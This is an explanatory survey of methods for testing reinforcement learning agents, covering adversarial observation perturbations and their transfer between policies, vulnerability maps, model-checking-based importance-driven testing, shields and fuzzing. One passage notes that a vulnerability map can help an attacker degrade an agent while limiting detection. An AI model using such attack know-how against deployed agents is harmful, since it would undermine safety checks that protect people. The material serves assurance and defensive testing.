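The ranking of inputs also depends on which cases are averaged. Suppose perturbing input A changes the action in half of all records and lowers the score by 2 points each time, while perturbing input B changes it in 1 per cent of records and lowers the score by 10 points. B looks five times as harmful as A if the average covers only the rollouts, but averaging over all records gives a loss of 1 point for A and 0.1 for B. The average over all records is more useful for deciding which sensor to protect against everyday faults, but a tester worried about rare disasters should also look at the largest losses.

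Other agents may be most vulnerable at other times. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents that choose actions using a learned model of their environment. Early perturbations were especially harmful across 20 simulated control tasks. These agents carry a summary of the past from step to step, so an early error can persist, whereas the CyberStrike networks process each observation independently. The two studies are only loosely comparable because Zhang, Tan and colleagues perturbed many images in each run.

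### Mapping the network's internal representation

Bissey and colleagues drew another map from the activity inside the policy network, whose last hidden layer produces 256 numbers for each observation. They used a method called t-SNE to plot the observations in two dimensions, placing those with similar numbers close together. They coloured each point to show how much the final number of enemy computers changed in response to perturbations at that observation.

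In one crowded region, perturbations rarely changed the result. They did more harm in sparse regions, and the researchers suggest that the policy had less training in such situations. This is plausible, but the plot can't establish it, because the points come from games played after training and t-SNE can distort how crowded a region looks. Perturbations late in a game also have less time to affect the result, however well trained the agent is. Counting how often the agent met similar situations during training would be a better test.

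The plot builds on ARLIN, an earlier MITRE toolkit. *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) used ARLIN to group a LunarLander agent's decisions into clusters and show how the agent moved between them. The network had predicted a low return in one cluster of failed landings but a high return in another, so its estimates gave no warning of the failures in the second cluster. A tester can trace which clusters lead to these unexpected failures and examine the decisions along the way.

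### Do the perturbations work on other policies?

Bissey and colleagues tried perturbations computed from one policy on other policies, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues had done with Atari agents. They used three A2C policies and two DQN policies, whose training differed in how unreliable the hackers' actions were, and tried each policy's perturbations on all five. One set of perturbations was meant to make the agent do nothing. The other was meant to make it take the action most typical of the source policy's lost games, measured by how many more times the action appeared in losses than in wins.

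Whether a perturbation changed the action depended mainly on the policy that received it. For the A2C policies, the success rate was roughly the same regardless of the perturbation's source policy or target action. Perturbations computed from the two DQN policies and tested on those same policies produced the intended action in 45.8 and 2.3 per cent of cases. Perturbations from other policies never produced the intended action in a DQN policy.

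The researchers conclude that A2C policies may be more vulnerable to transferred attacks than DQN policies in this game. But if the source of a perturbation makes no difference, the A2C policies may be sensitive to any change in those inputs, and random changes might work just as well. Testing random changes to the same inputs would show whether they do. The tests also counted changed actions rather than measuring the resulting harm, and an action counted as changed even if only one of the four hackers received a new assignment.

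The DQN result doesn't seem to hold generally. Wu and colleagues report that attacks computed for A2C policies can markedly reduce the return of policies trained with other algorithms, although the attacker has to perturb more often.

### Using the map

A tester could use the map to decide which inputs to protect. For example, the CyberStrike agent might eavesdrop a second time before acting on what it knows about R2's defenders. The tester could also use the map to choose which steps to test again, with more rollouts and with several perturbations at once, and could add situations from the vulnerable regions to the agent's training.

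Bissey and colleagues tested none of these uses. They argue that if weaknesses are tied to particular inputs and steps, there should be ways to train against them, but they leave this to future research.

An experiment by Gross, Simão and colleagues suggests that such training can backfire. They trained their taxi agent for another 5,000 episodes while perturbing the input that had made it drive around endlessly. That input's impact fell from 0.19 to 0, but every other input then had an impact of 1, the highest possible. A tester who retrains a policy on the worst entries in a map therefore needs to map the policy again afterwards.

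The CyberStrike rankings also come from one small game with a particular network layout. In a layout where R3 does not defend R2, the top-ranked input might hardly matter. The procedure should be easier to reuse than the ranking, as long as the simulator can resume from a recorded state.

A vulnerability map could also help an attacker. In *Exploiting explainability for reinforcement learning model assurance*, Tapley and Weissman (2024) used ARLIN's output to reduce an agent's performance while limiting the risk of detection.

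### Generating states instead of recording them

A map made from recordings covers only situations that occurred in the recorded games. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generated new situations. They trained a network on 10,000 frames to turn lists of 100 numbers into realistic game images. The frames came from the agent's play, with 10 per cent of actions chosen at random. The training put extra weight on the parts of the image that most affected the agent's output, so that small but important objects, like the ball in Pong, did not disappear from the generated images.

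A search then adjusts the 100 numbers until the image scores well on a target set by the tester. One target is a smoothed version of the action-value gap, which produces states that are critical according to the agent's network. Other targets favor states where even the best action has a low estimated value, or where the agent rates one chosen action highly.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When the researchers searched for states where the agent rated a particular action highly, many of the images showed very little oxygen. This happened for every action, although going up is the only sensible choice when oxygen is low. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, and in ordinary games it did die mostly of suffocation.

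The researchers also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. They generated 16 states with a low expected return. These featured other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When they moved the agent to a simulator where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, it ran people over.

Recordings from the first simulator would have contained few such pedestrians, so perturbing those recordings would probably have missed this fault. The generated images did not show the fault directly either. The researchers had to notice that something was missing, which people often fail to do, as Huang and colleagues found in their Pong study.

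The generated images differed from the training frames. In the driving experiments, on average about a quarter of an image's pixels were clearly different from those in the closest training frame. However, the images may show impossible situations or lose important details. When agents played from the generator's reconstructions of real frames, the Pong score stayed at its normal 14, but the Q*bert score fell from 64 to 31.

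A generated image also has no corresponding simulator state, so a tester can't continue the game from there or calculate a property impact. To check whether a suspected weakness is real, the tester has to create a similar situation in the simulator, as Rupprecht and colleagues did with the distracted pedestrians.

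## Testing the most important decisions first, with guarantees

Recorded games cover only some situations. A tester can cover them all with a complete model of the environment, which lists every state and the probability of every transition. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) use such a model in *Test Where Decisions Matter* to choose which of a policy's decisions to check first. Their method, importance-driven testing, can prove a policy safe or unsafe in every state of the model after checking its decisions in only some states.

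The tester supplies the model, a safety rule such as "never enter the lava", and a threshold δ, the lowest acceptable probability of obeying the rule. The tester must also be able to give the policy a state and see which action it chooses, but doesn't need the network's weights.

### Upper and lower bounds on safety

Before the first query, the tester knows nothing about what the policy does. Pranger and colleagues therefore start with two probabilities for each state s:

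optimistic estimate = highest probability of obeying the rule from s, over all policies

pessimistic estimate = lowest probability of obeying the rule from s, over all policies

A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely a system is to obey a rule, finds both by working backwards. If the rule forbids certain states, the estimates are always 0 there, and with no steps left they are 1 everywhere else. With n steps left, the optimistic estimate for a permitted state is

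e(s, n) = max Σ p(s′ | s, a) × e(s′, n − 1), over all actions a

The sum covers all possible next states s′. The pessimistic estimate uses the minimum instead of the maximum. If the task has no time limit, the program repeats the calculation until the values converge.

The tested policy's probability lies between the two estimates. If the pessimistic estimate for a state is at least δ, the policy is safe from that state even if it makes the worst choice in every untested state. If the optimistic estimate is below δ, the policy is unsafe from that state however well it chooses in the untested ones. States that meet neither condition are undecided.

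The next queries go to the states with the highest rank:

rank(s) = max e(s, a) − min e(s, a), over all actions a

Here e(s, a) is the probability of obeying the rule if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The formula matches the action-value gap, but its values come from the model, so it includes dangers even if the agent's network never learned about them. Grushin and colleagues had rejected comparisons with the best possible policy because finding that policy may be harder than training the agent, but finding it is routine when the model is finite and its probabilities are known.

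The full procedure is:

1. Calculate both estimates and sort the states into safe, unsafe and undecided.
2. Stop if the estimates differ by less than a chosen amount in every state.
3. Rank the states and query the policy in the highest-ranked ones.
4. Delete the actions that the policy did not choose in those states from the model, and return to step 1.

Deleting actions leaves fewer possible policies, so the highest probability among them can't rise and the lowest can't fall. These two estimates can therefore only move closer together. The tested policy always stays in the set, so its true probability stays between them. If the tester queries every state, only one policy remains and the two estimates are equal.

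Pranger and colleagues describe this testing order as optimal because it always checks the states that matter most for safety. They do not prove that it needs the fewest queries, and testing a top-ranked state in a remote part of the state space may reveal nothing about other states.

### One query on the bridge

For the bridge robot, with the rule "never fall" and δ at 1, the estimates are:

| State | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate | Rank | Pessimistic estimate after querying Bridge |
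|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Junction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only Bridge has a rank above zero. The policy chooses *keep* there, so the tester deletes *turn* from the model, which makes falling impossible. One query proves the policy safe from all three states. If the policy had chosen *turn*, the optimistic estimates for Bridge and Floor would both have dropped to 0, because every route from Floor crosses the bridge.

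Junction needs no query. A wrong turn there loses 10 points, but the robot can't fall, so the decision has no importance under this rule.

In an appendix, Pranger and colleagues replace the probability of obeying a rule with the expected return. The ranks in the bridge example are then 1 at Floor, 20 at Bridge and 10 at Junction. Suppose the tester requires a return of at least 9 and queries one state at a time. The pessimistic returns start at −11 from Floor, −10 from Bridge and 0 from Junction. Querying Bridge raises them to −1, 0 and 0, and querying Junction raises them to 9, 10 and 10. The policy now meets the requirement from all three states. The tester doesn't need to query Floor, because even a needless turn there lowers the return by only 1 point.

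### How importance spreads back from a mistake

Consider a robot that has two chances to brake before a wall, where braking at either is enough. If it brakes at both, McNamee and Chockler's measure scores both decisions zero. Importance-driven testing handles this case better. It gives the second chance a rank of 1, because braking is then the only way to avoid the wall, and the first a rank of 0, because the robot can still brake later.

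If the robot brakes at the second chance, one query proves both states safe. If it doesn't, the optimistic estimate for the second chance falls to 0 and the rank of the first chance rises to 1, so the tester checks the first chance next. Each mistake raises the rank of the states leading up to it, so the tester works backward until it reaches states from which the policy avoids the danger.

The number of unsafe states doesn't measure how many accidents are likely, because the agent may never reach some of those states in ordinary runs. For example, a robot with two chances to brake might brake only at the first. It is safe from that point and never reaches the second chance in ordinary runs, but the second chance still counts as an unsafe state because the robot would fail to brake if it started there.

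### Results in a gridworld, a drone task and a city map

The first experiment used a grid of 49 cells in which the agent could face four ways, giving 196 states. Slippery tiles surrounded a patch of lava. When the agent moved forward on a slippery tile, it reached the intended tile only a third of the time and otherwise slid sideways. The rule was never to enter the lava, and δ was set to 1.

Pranger and colleagues trained one policy from a single starting position. After 33 queries over five rounds, they had proved it safe in 145 states and unsafe in 51. When they queried states in random order instead, they had to check nearly all 196. A second policy, trained from random starting positions, needed only one round of queries and was safe in every state where safety was possible. The first policy's 51 unsafe states may include some where no policy could have obeyed the rule.

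In the second experiment, a simulated drone had to avoid buildings and stay within a set area with a probability of at least 0.95. The researchers tested five controllers, each for a different level of wind noise. The model had 25,517 states, and they queried 500 per round. An unsafe state in the table is avoidable if a better policy could have met the threshold from that state.

| Wind noise | Avoidable unsafe states | Time in order of importance (seconds) | Time in random order (seconds) |
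|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 | 1,793 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 | 2,227 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 | 2,570 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 | 2,844 |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 | 4,016 |

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) computed the controllers from a model of the drone and designed them to be safe. The faults at high noise are therefore a good sign that the testing method can find problems its users don't expect. But the experiment is not evidence about trained neural networks.

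The return-based version used a 426-state map of part of Barcelona. An agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. The queries concentrated on crossings, where the choice of road affects the length of the route. The method found that one policy made wrong decisions at several crossings and proved that another policy was optimal from every state.

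### Comparison with random testing

Pranger and colleagues also ran the policies from random states without the model. In the drone task, 50,000 queries in runs of at most three steps produced an average of 613 failed tests at noise 0.75 and 1,120 at noise 1.0. These numbers aren't comparable with the 15 and 775 avoidable unsafe states. A random test fails if the drone crashes once, even from a state where the policy has a 99 per cent chance of staying safe or where no policy could have met the threshold. It can also pass from a state where the risk is too high.

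On the Barcelona map, random testing found only about 13 failing starting states with 2,000 queries. But each run could use up to 100 queries, so the budget covered only 20 full-length runs. The comparison therefore reflects how many queries long runs use more than how well random testing finds faults. Random testing also has the advantage of needing only a simulator, like the searches for starting conditions that make an agent fail.

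### When fewer queries save time

In the gridworld, importance-driven testing took 12.3 seconds and testing in random order took 25.6 seconds, of which queries took only 0.1 and 0.4 seconds respectively. In the drone task at the lowest noise level, queries took about 0.02 of the 270 seconds. Most of the time saved came from running fewer rounds, each of which recalculates the estimates for the whole model.

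A tester could avoid the repeated rounds by querying every state up front and running the model checker once. Pranger and colleagues do not report timings for this, but it would probably have been faster than either method they compared, because querying took so little time in both tasks.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes another alternative, a tool called COOL-MC. It begins in one starting state, queries the policy in every state the policy can reach from there, and adds to its model only the transitions that follow from the chosen actions. For the bridge robot, this takes three queries and gives the exact probability of falling when the robot starts in Floor. COOL-MC doesn't classify states that the policy never reaches, which is a drawback if a disturbance could put the agent in one of them.

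Checking decisions in order of importance makes the most sense when queries are slow or the tester may run out of time. If testing stops early, any proof that a state is safe or unsafe still holds.

### Clustering in Atari Skiing

The largest experiment tested a publicly available policy for Atari Skiing, in which the player steers a skier down a slope between trees and poles. The skier's position, tilt and speed give about 2.2 million states. The rule was to avoid every collision for 200 steps.

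To reduce testing, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states with ranks above 0.8 into clusters and ran the agent from a random fifth of the states in each cluster. They marked the whole cluster unsafe if any run broke the rule, and safe otherwise. With clusters of 25 states on average, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Clustering reduced the total time from 127 to 86 minutes and the time spent running the policy from 36 to 8.5 minutes. The policy avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

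Clustering gives up the guarantee. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe, testing five states misses it 80 per cent of the time. If five are unsafe, the test still misses all of them 29 per cent of the time. The model then treats the whole cluster as safe, which can make the states leading to it look safer than they are.

Safe states are also often labelled unsafe, because a single failed run marks every state in its cluster as unsafe. Larger clusters exaggerated the unsafe regions more, so Pranger and colleagues had to run more tests around the edges of those regions. They therefore needed fewer tests with clusters of 25 states than with clusters of 150.

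### What the guarantee covers

Without clustering, the proof is only as reliable as the model. If wind can push the real robot off the bridge but the model omits this, the robot can fall even though the tester has proved it safe.

Wrong probabilities cause the same problem. The study that supplied the drone controllers compared a model that used a single estimate for each transition probability with one that used a range. Under strong turbulence, the controller succeeded much less often than the single estimates predicted, but at least as often as the lower bounds calculated from the ranges. Importance-driven testing uses single probabilities, so errors in them would carry over into its proofs.

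The guarantee also assumes that the policy observes the true state. On Bridge, a sensor error above 3 makes the robot turn, and querying the policy there would not reveal this. A tester could allow for such errors by leaving in the model every action that an error within a set budget could cause, instead of deleting all but one. With a budget of 0.25, *keep* is still the only possible action on Bridge and the proof holds, but with a budget above 3, both actions stay in the model and the pessimistic estimate remains 0.

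A policy with memory is harder to test, because it may choose different actions in the same state depending on what came before. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes verifying such policies as an open problem. A verifier has to consider every memory the agent could have formed, and existing methods tend to include impossible ones.

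Importance-driven testing scales better with network size than verifying the network directly, because it uses only the network's actions. Direct verification can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Importance-driven testing is limited instead by the number of states in the model, which multiplies with each variable the tester adds.

### Policies that choose at random

Pranger and colleagues' method requires a deterministic policy, and they leave random ones to future work. The necessary change to the model is known. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, verify policies that choose at random. Such methods average the transitions over the policy's actions:

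p(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a

In importance-driven testing, the tester could replace all the actions in a queried state with this average instead of deleting all but one. The bounds would still tighten, because an average is never above the best action or below the worst.

A tester could avoid the issue by checking only the policy's most likely action in each state, but this can hide a fault. If the bridge robot sampled its actions from its softmax probabilities, it would fall in about 5 per cent of crossings, but a test of only its most likely actions would show no falls.

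### Models learned from data

Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, which are seldom available for real systems. A tester without exact probabilities can estimate a range for each one from data. Suppose the action keep makes the robot slip off Bridge with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. After the query on Bridge, the pessimistic estimate is 0.95 and the optimistic one is 0.99. If δ is 0.9, the policy is safe. If δ is 0.97, the state remains undecided, and further queries can't help because the remaining uncertainty is about the probability of slipping.

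Narrow ranges require a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for such ranges, gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points either way after 1,000 crossings, at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 18,400 crossings. If all the ranges in a model must hold at once, each has to be wider.

Recent studies use such ranges for shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions while an agent runs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields based on single probability estimates can fail to keep an agent safe. Its shield considers the worst probabilities within each range and guarantees safety with high confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) narrows the ranges as the agent gathers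 experience and updates the shield to match. These calculations could also supply the bounds for importance-driven testing, although neither study uses them that way.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the tester knows which transitions are possible and only has to learn how likely they are. Without some such knowledge, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove that samples alone can't provide a guarantee. They consider whether a fixed policy is certain to reach a target eventually. If the only route to the target is a transition with probability ε, then until that transition occurs in the data, the environment looks exactly like one where the target is unreachable. Seeing the transition with 95 per cent confidence takes at least

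N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

samples, or about 30,000 if ε is 0.0001. Since ε is unknown and could be smaller, no fixed number of samples is always enough. The same difficulty arises if the rare transition is a fall from the bridge.

A known minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities, p_min, restores the guarantee, but the requirements are severe. If D is the largest number of steps needed to reach the target from any state, the total error in the learned probabilities must be below

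(p_min / 2)ᴰ / D

With p_min at 0.1 and D at 5, this is about 0.00000006. The condition may be stricter than necessary. Akshay and colleagues tried seven small environments, and the proof from the approximate model held in the true environment every time, including in three cases that did not meet even a weaker version of the condition.

### Continuous environments

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a tester can't list every state. Pranger and colleagues suggest learning a finite model instead. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a method for this, called CASTLE. CASTLE records runs of an agent, reduces the number of variables, groups similar states into clusters and learns the transition probabilities between them. It then computes a policy from the model, runs that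 policy in the real environment and uses the new data to improve the model.

The resulting models produced policies that solved four standard control tasks. In LunarLander, these policies did at least as well as deep reinforcement learning. But a model that is good enough for planning can still underestimate a rare danger, and CASTLE sets no limit on this error. Clusters also complicate the queries, because the tested policy may act differently in different parts of a cluster, so a single query no longer shows what it does throughout.

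*VESPA* (2026) calculates bounds on what a policy can do from every state in a region, so a proof holds for the whole region. When a proof fails, the bounds may just be too loose. In one task, the method found no proof for 2,737 starting regions across six policies. Simulation found a run that missed the goal in 2,698 of them, so loose bounds could explain at most 39 of the failed proofs. But the tested policies were decision trees, and a large neural network would be harder to bound so tightly.

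## Searching for starting conditions that make an agent fail

Proofs about every state require a complete model of the environment. A tester with only a simulator can still choose how each episode starts, let the agent run undisturbed and see whether it fails. A good agent succeeds from nearly every start, so the hard part is deciding which ones to try.

### Predicting which starts will fail

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability that an agent will fail from given starting conditions. Training this network requires examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. They therefore used records from earlier in the same agent's training, when it failed more often, and gave the network an additional input showing how far training had progressed in each case.

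One program for finding failures draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk of failure, and repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. A 2018 test covered five driving agents and five simulated humanoids that had to stay standing. For the median driving agent, the search needed an average of 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the median humanoid, it needed 33, compared with 110,000. The humanoid search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor.

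A search that concentrates on difficult starting conditions overestimates how often the agent fails unless the results are weighted. If one kind of start makes up 1 per cent of ordinary episodes but 10 per cent of the tests, each failure from it counts as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate a humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

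The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If a weakness appears only late in training, the predictor may rate the relevant starts as safe. A simpler method, rerunning the starts that caused failures during training, can also miss failures. It took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid, and it found none in one humanoid that had learned to handle all of those starts but still failed from others.

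### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied it to trained policies, with the start of the episode as the input. Their algorithm, also called MDPFuzz, works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of random starts and run the agent from each.
2. Change each start slightly, run the agent again, and divide the change in return by the size of the change to the start. The result is the start's sensitivity.
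3. Pick a start from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three starts have sensitivities of 1, 3 and 6, their chances are 10, 30 and 60 per cent.
4. Alter the chosen start at random, check that it is still valid, and run the agent from it.
5. If the agent fails, record the new start as a failure.
6. If it succeeds, add the new start to the pool if the return was lower than before or the run was unlike earlier ones.
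7. Go back to step 3 until time runs out.

Keeping starts with lower returns lets the search approach a failure in small steps. To judge whether a run is unlike earlier ones, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs cover its sequence of states:

density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Two statistical models estimate density, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. A low density means that the run is new.

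Pang and colleagues changed only the starting conditions because altering a scene halfway through a run could produce a sequence of events that would never otherwise happen. In 12 hours, their tool, MDPFuzz, found between 81 and 162 failures in each of five systems, including two driving agents and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They reported that prioritizing new runs increased the number of failures found.

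A replication by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024), *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, contradicted this and found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the pool stored the state at the end of each run instead of the start, so later tests began from episodes that were already over. With the bugs fixed, a simpler fuzzer without the density calculation found more failures in three of the four tasks they reran.

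Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote both versions and gave each 5,000 tests in seven tasks. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as the other, and in the aircraft task it found 175 per cent more. The density calculation more than doubled the running time in every task except the driving simulator CARLA. Both fuzzers beat random testing in every task except LunarLander, where only about 0.5 per cent of starts led to failure. The failing starts there were clustered, which should have helped the fuzzers.

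### Boundary states

Another approach is to find dangerous states without using the agent and then start the agent there. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) calls a state bad if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it. In a boundary state, an agent can still avoid failure if it chooses correctly, but at least one action can lead to a bad state.

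Their program finds boundary states with a depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and backs up if it ends in failure. In the bridge example, suppose that falling is unsafe, reaching Junction is the goal, and the program always tries *turn* before *keep*:

1. At Floor, it tries *turn* and reaches Bridge.
2. On Bridge, it tries *turn* and falls.
3. It goes back to Bridge and tries *keep*, which leads to Junction, so the search ends.
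4. It records the successful route and marks Bridge as a boundary state, because it had to back out of a failure there.

The search results depend on the order in which the program tries the actions. If it had tried *keep* first, it would have reached Junction without discovering the drop, and Bridge would not be on its list. A tester can reduce the risk of missing such states by repeating the search with the actions in a different order.

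If the environment is random, the program has to repeat each action to find its possible results. It takes 22 repetitions to have a 90 per cent chance of getting a result with a probability of 0.1 at least once.

Tappler, Cano and colleagues tested agents trained to play Super Mario Bros. They replayed the recorded actions to bring each agent to a boundary state, then let its policy take over for 40 steps. The agent with the most available actions failed about 38 per cent of these tests, and an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10 per cent. The recorded route went on to finish the level, so success was possible from every start. In some places, an agent that passed the test at the boundary state failed when it started a few steps earlier or later.

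*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that testing along a single route may miss some dangers, and that trying every action from many states is slow when there are many actions. Its method, STARLA, uses a genetic search over whole episodes. A classifier trained on successful and failed episodes predicts each episode's probability of failure, and the search combines and alters the episodes with the highest predicted probabilities. STARLA isn't tied to one route, but it needs the agent's action values and enough failed episodes to train the classifier. Combining two episodes can also produce a sequence that the policy would never follow, so a tester should confirm each failure by running the agent.

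### When a failure counts as a fault

If a robot starts in mid-air beside the bridge, it will fall whatever its policy does. A failure is evidence of a fault only if the agent could have done better from the same start. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, therefore define a bug state as one where the policy's expected return is lower than it could be:

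V*(s) > V_π(s)

V_π(s) is the policy's expected return from state s, and V*(s) is the highest expected return any policy could achieve from s. Calculating V* exactly means finding the best possible policy, which is usually impractical. But to prove a state is a bug state, a tester only needs a reference policy that does better there than the policy under test.

Kang and colleagues independently trained a second policy for each task and counted a failure only if that policy succeeded from the same start. This check can discard genuine faults, because both policies may fail from a start that a better policy could handle. In random tests, the second policies never failed in the two simpler tasks, but the one for CARLA failed 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for the tested agent. The check could therefore have discarded up to about a third of that agent's failures in random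 tests.

Eniser and colleagues avoid the need for a second policy by comparing the policy's results in two versions of the same situation. A state s′ is an easier version of s if every solution for s also works for s′. The best possible return from s′ must then be at least as high as the policy's return from s:

V*(s′) ≥ V*(s) ≥ V_π(s)

If the policy does worse from an easier state s′ than from the original state s, it could have done better from s′, so s′ is a bug state. For example, a robot that crosses a narrow bridge but falls off a wider one could have crossed the wider one. To allow for randomness, Eniser and colleagues run the policy several times from both states and report a bug only if the easier state gives the lower return every time. This test doesn't detect the failure of a robot that falls off both bridges.

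### Five fuzzers and random testing

Earlier studies had used different tasks and measures, so in 2026 Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and random testing under the same conditions. They gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA. The agents failed in 1.1 per cent of random tests in MountainCar, 1.6 per cent in BipedalWalker and 7.2 per cent in CARLA.

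The researchers used a version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication. QDFuzz looks for failures in which the agent behaves in different ways, and CureFuzz favours situations that a separate network predicts poorly. G-Model uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to generate starting conditions. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. The table gives the average number of distinct failures, with the percentage of tests that produced them in brackets.

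| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9) | 8,026 (1.8) | 157 (6.6) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3) | 11,945 (3.3) | 291 (15.2) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2) | 7,330 (5.6) | 195 (9.0) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5) | 1,050 (1.0) | 188 (7.9) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2) | 1,000 (1.1) | 140 (6.3) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2) | 97 (1.3) | 77 (3.8) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in every task, but random testing came second in the two simpler ones. In MountainCar the gap was only 2 per cent. Random testing does well there because it takes almost no time to choose a starting condition, so it ran about 627,000 tests in MountainCar, compared with about 86,000 for CureFuzz. In CARLA, where the simulation is slow, all the methods ran roughly 2,000 tests and choosing good starting conditions mattered more. MDPFuzz's failure count there varied greatly between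 the five runs, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

The percentage of tests that reveal a failure matters more than the total number of failures when each test takes a lot of time or compute. In BipedalWalker, a QDFuzz test was about three times as likely to reveal a failure as a random one, although QDFuzz found fewer failures than random testing in 12 hours. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in each of the five BipedalWalker runs, the same as the number of starts in its initial pool. It probably discards a start after its first failure, which would fit the researchers' observation that it ran out of starts before the 12 hours were up.

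Two failures counted as distinct if either the start or the agent's path differed, so small changes to one failing start could produce thousands of distinct failures. For this reason, Kang and colleagues also grouped similar starts and similar paths into clusters. The table gives the average number of clusters.

| Method | BipedalWalker, starts | BipedalWalker, paths | CARLA, starts | CARLA, paths |
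|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In MountainCar, the failures found by each method formed 2 clusters of paths and between 2 and 2.8 clusters of starts. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds of path, while random testing found about half as many failures and three times as many kinds of path. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz had the most varied starts, but they led to only two kinds of path. The starts that produced failures had little overlap between methods, so Kang and colleagues recommend using several methods.

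They also measured how early each method found its failures, using the area under a graph of failures against time. MDPFuzz scored 8 per cent higher than random testing in MountainCar, 61 per cent higher in BipedalWalker and 73 per cent higher in CARLA. The average number of alterations behind each failure in MountainCar was about one for MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. This measure probably counts the successive alterations between an original starting condition and the failing one. It can't count all the tests, because only 1.3 per cent of MDPFuzz's tests in MountainCar ended in failure.

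### Starting with the hardest tasks

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that return is a poor guide to finding failures once an agent performs well. In CartPole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so a fuzzer can't use return to distinguish a run that nearly failed from an easy success. In LunarLander, successful runs that start near the middle of the range earn low returns, which draws the search away from the failures near one corner.

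Prior Random Testing (PRT) relies on a person's knowledge of what makes the task hard. In CartPole, for example, the hardest starts are those furthest from the balanced position. PRT tests the hardest values first. By default it begins at the edges of each range, but the tester can redirect it to the middle if the hardest starts are there. It then spreads its tests evenly by placing each new one far from the earlier ones. With tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next goes near 1 and the one after that near 0.5.

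Lin, Meng and Zheng tested agents that failed in only 0.06 to 0.23 per cent of random tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Method | CartPole | LunarLander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
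| QDFuzz | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

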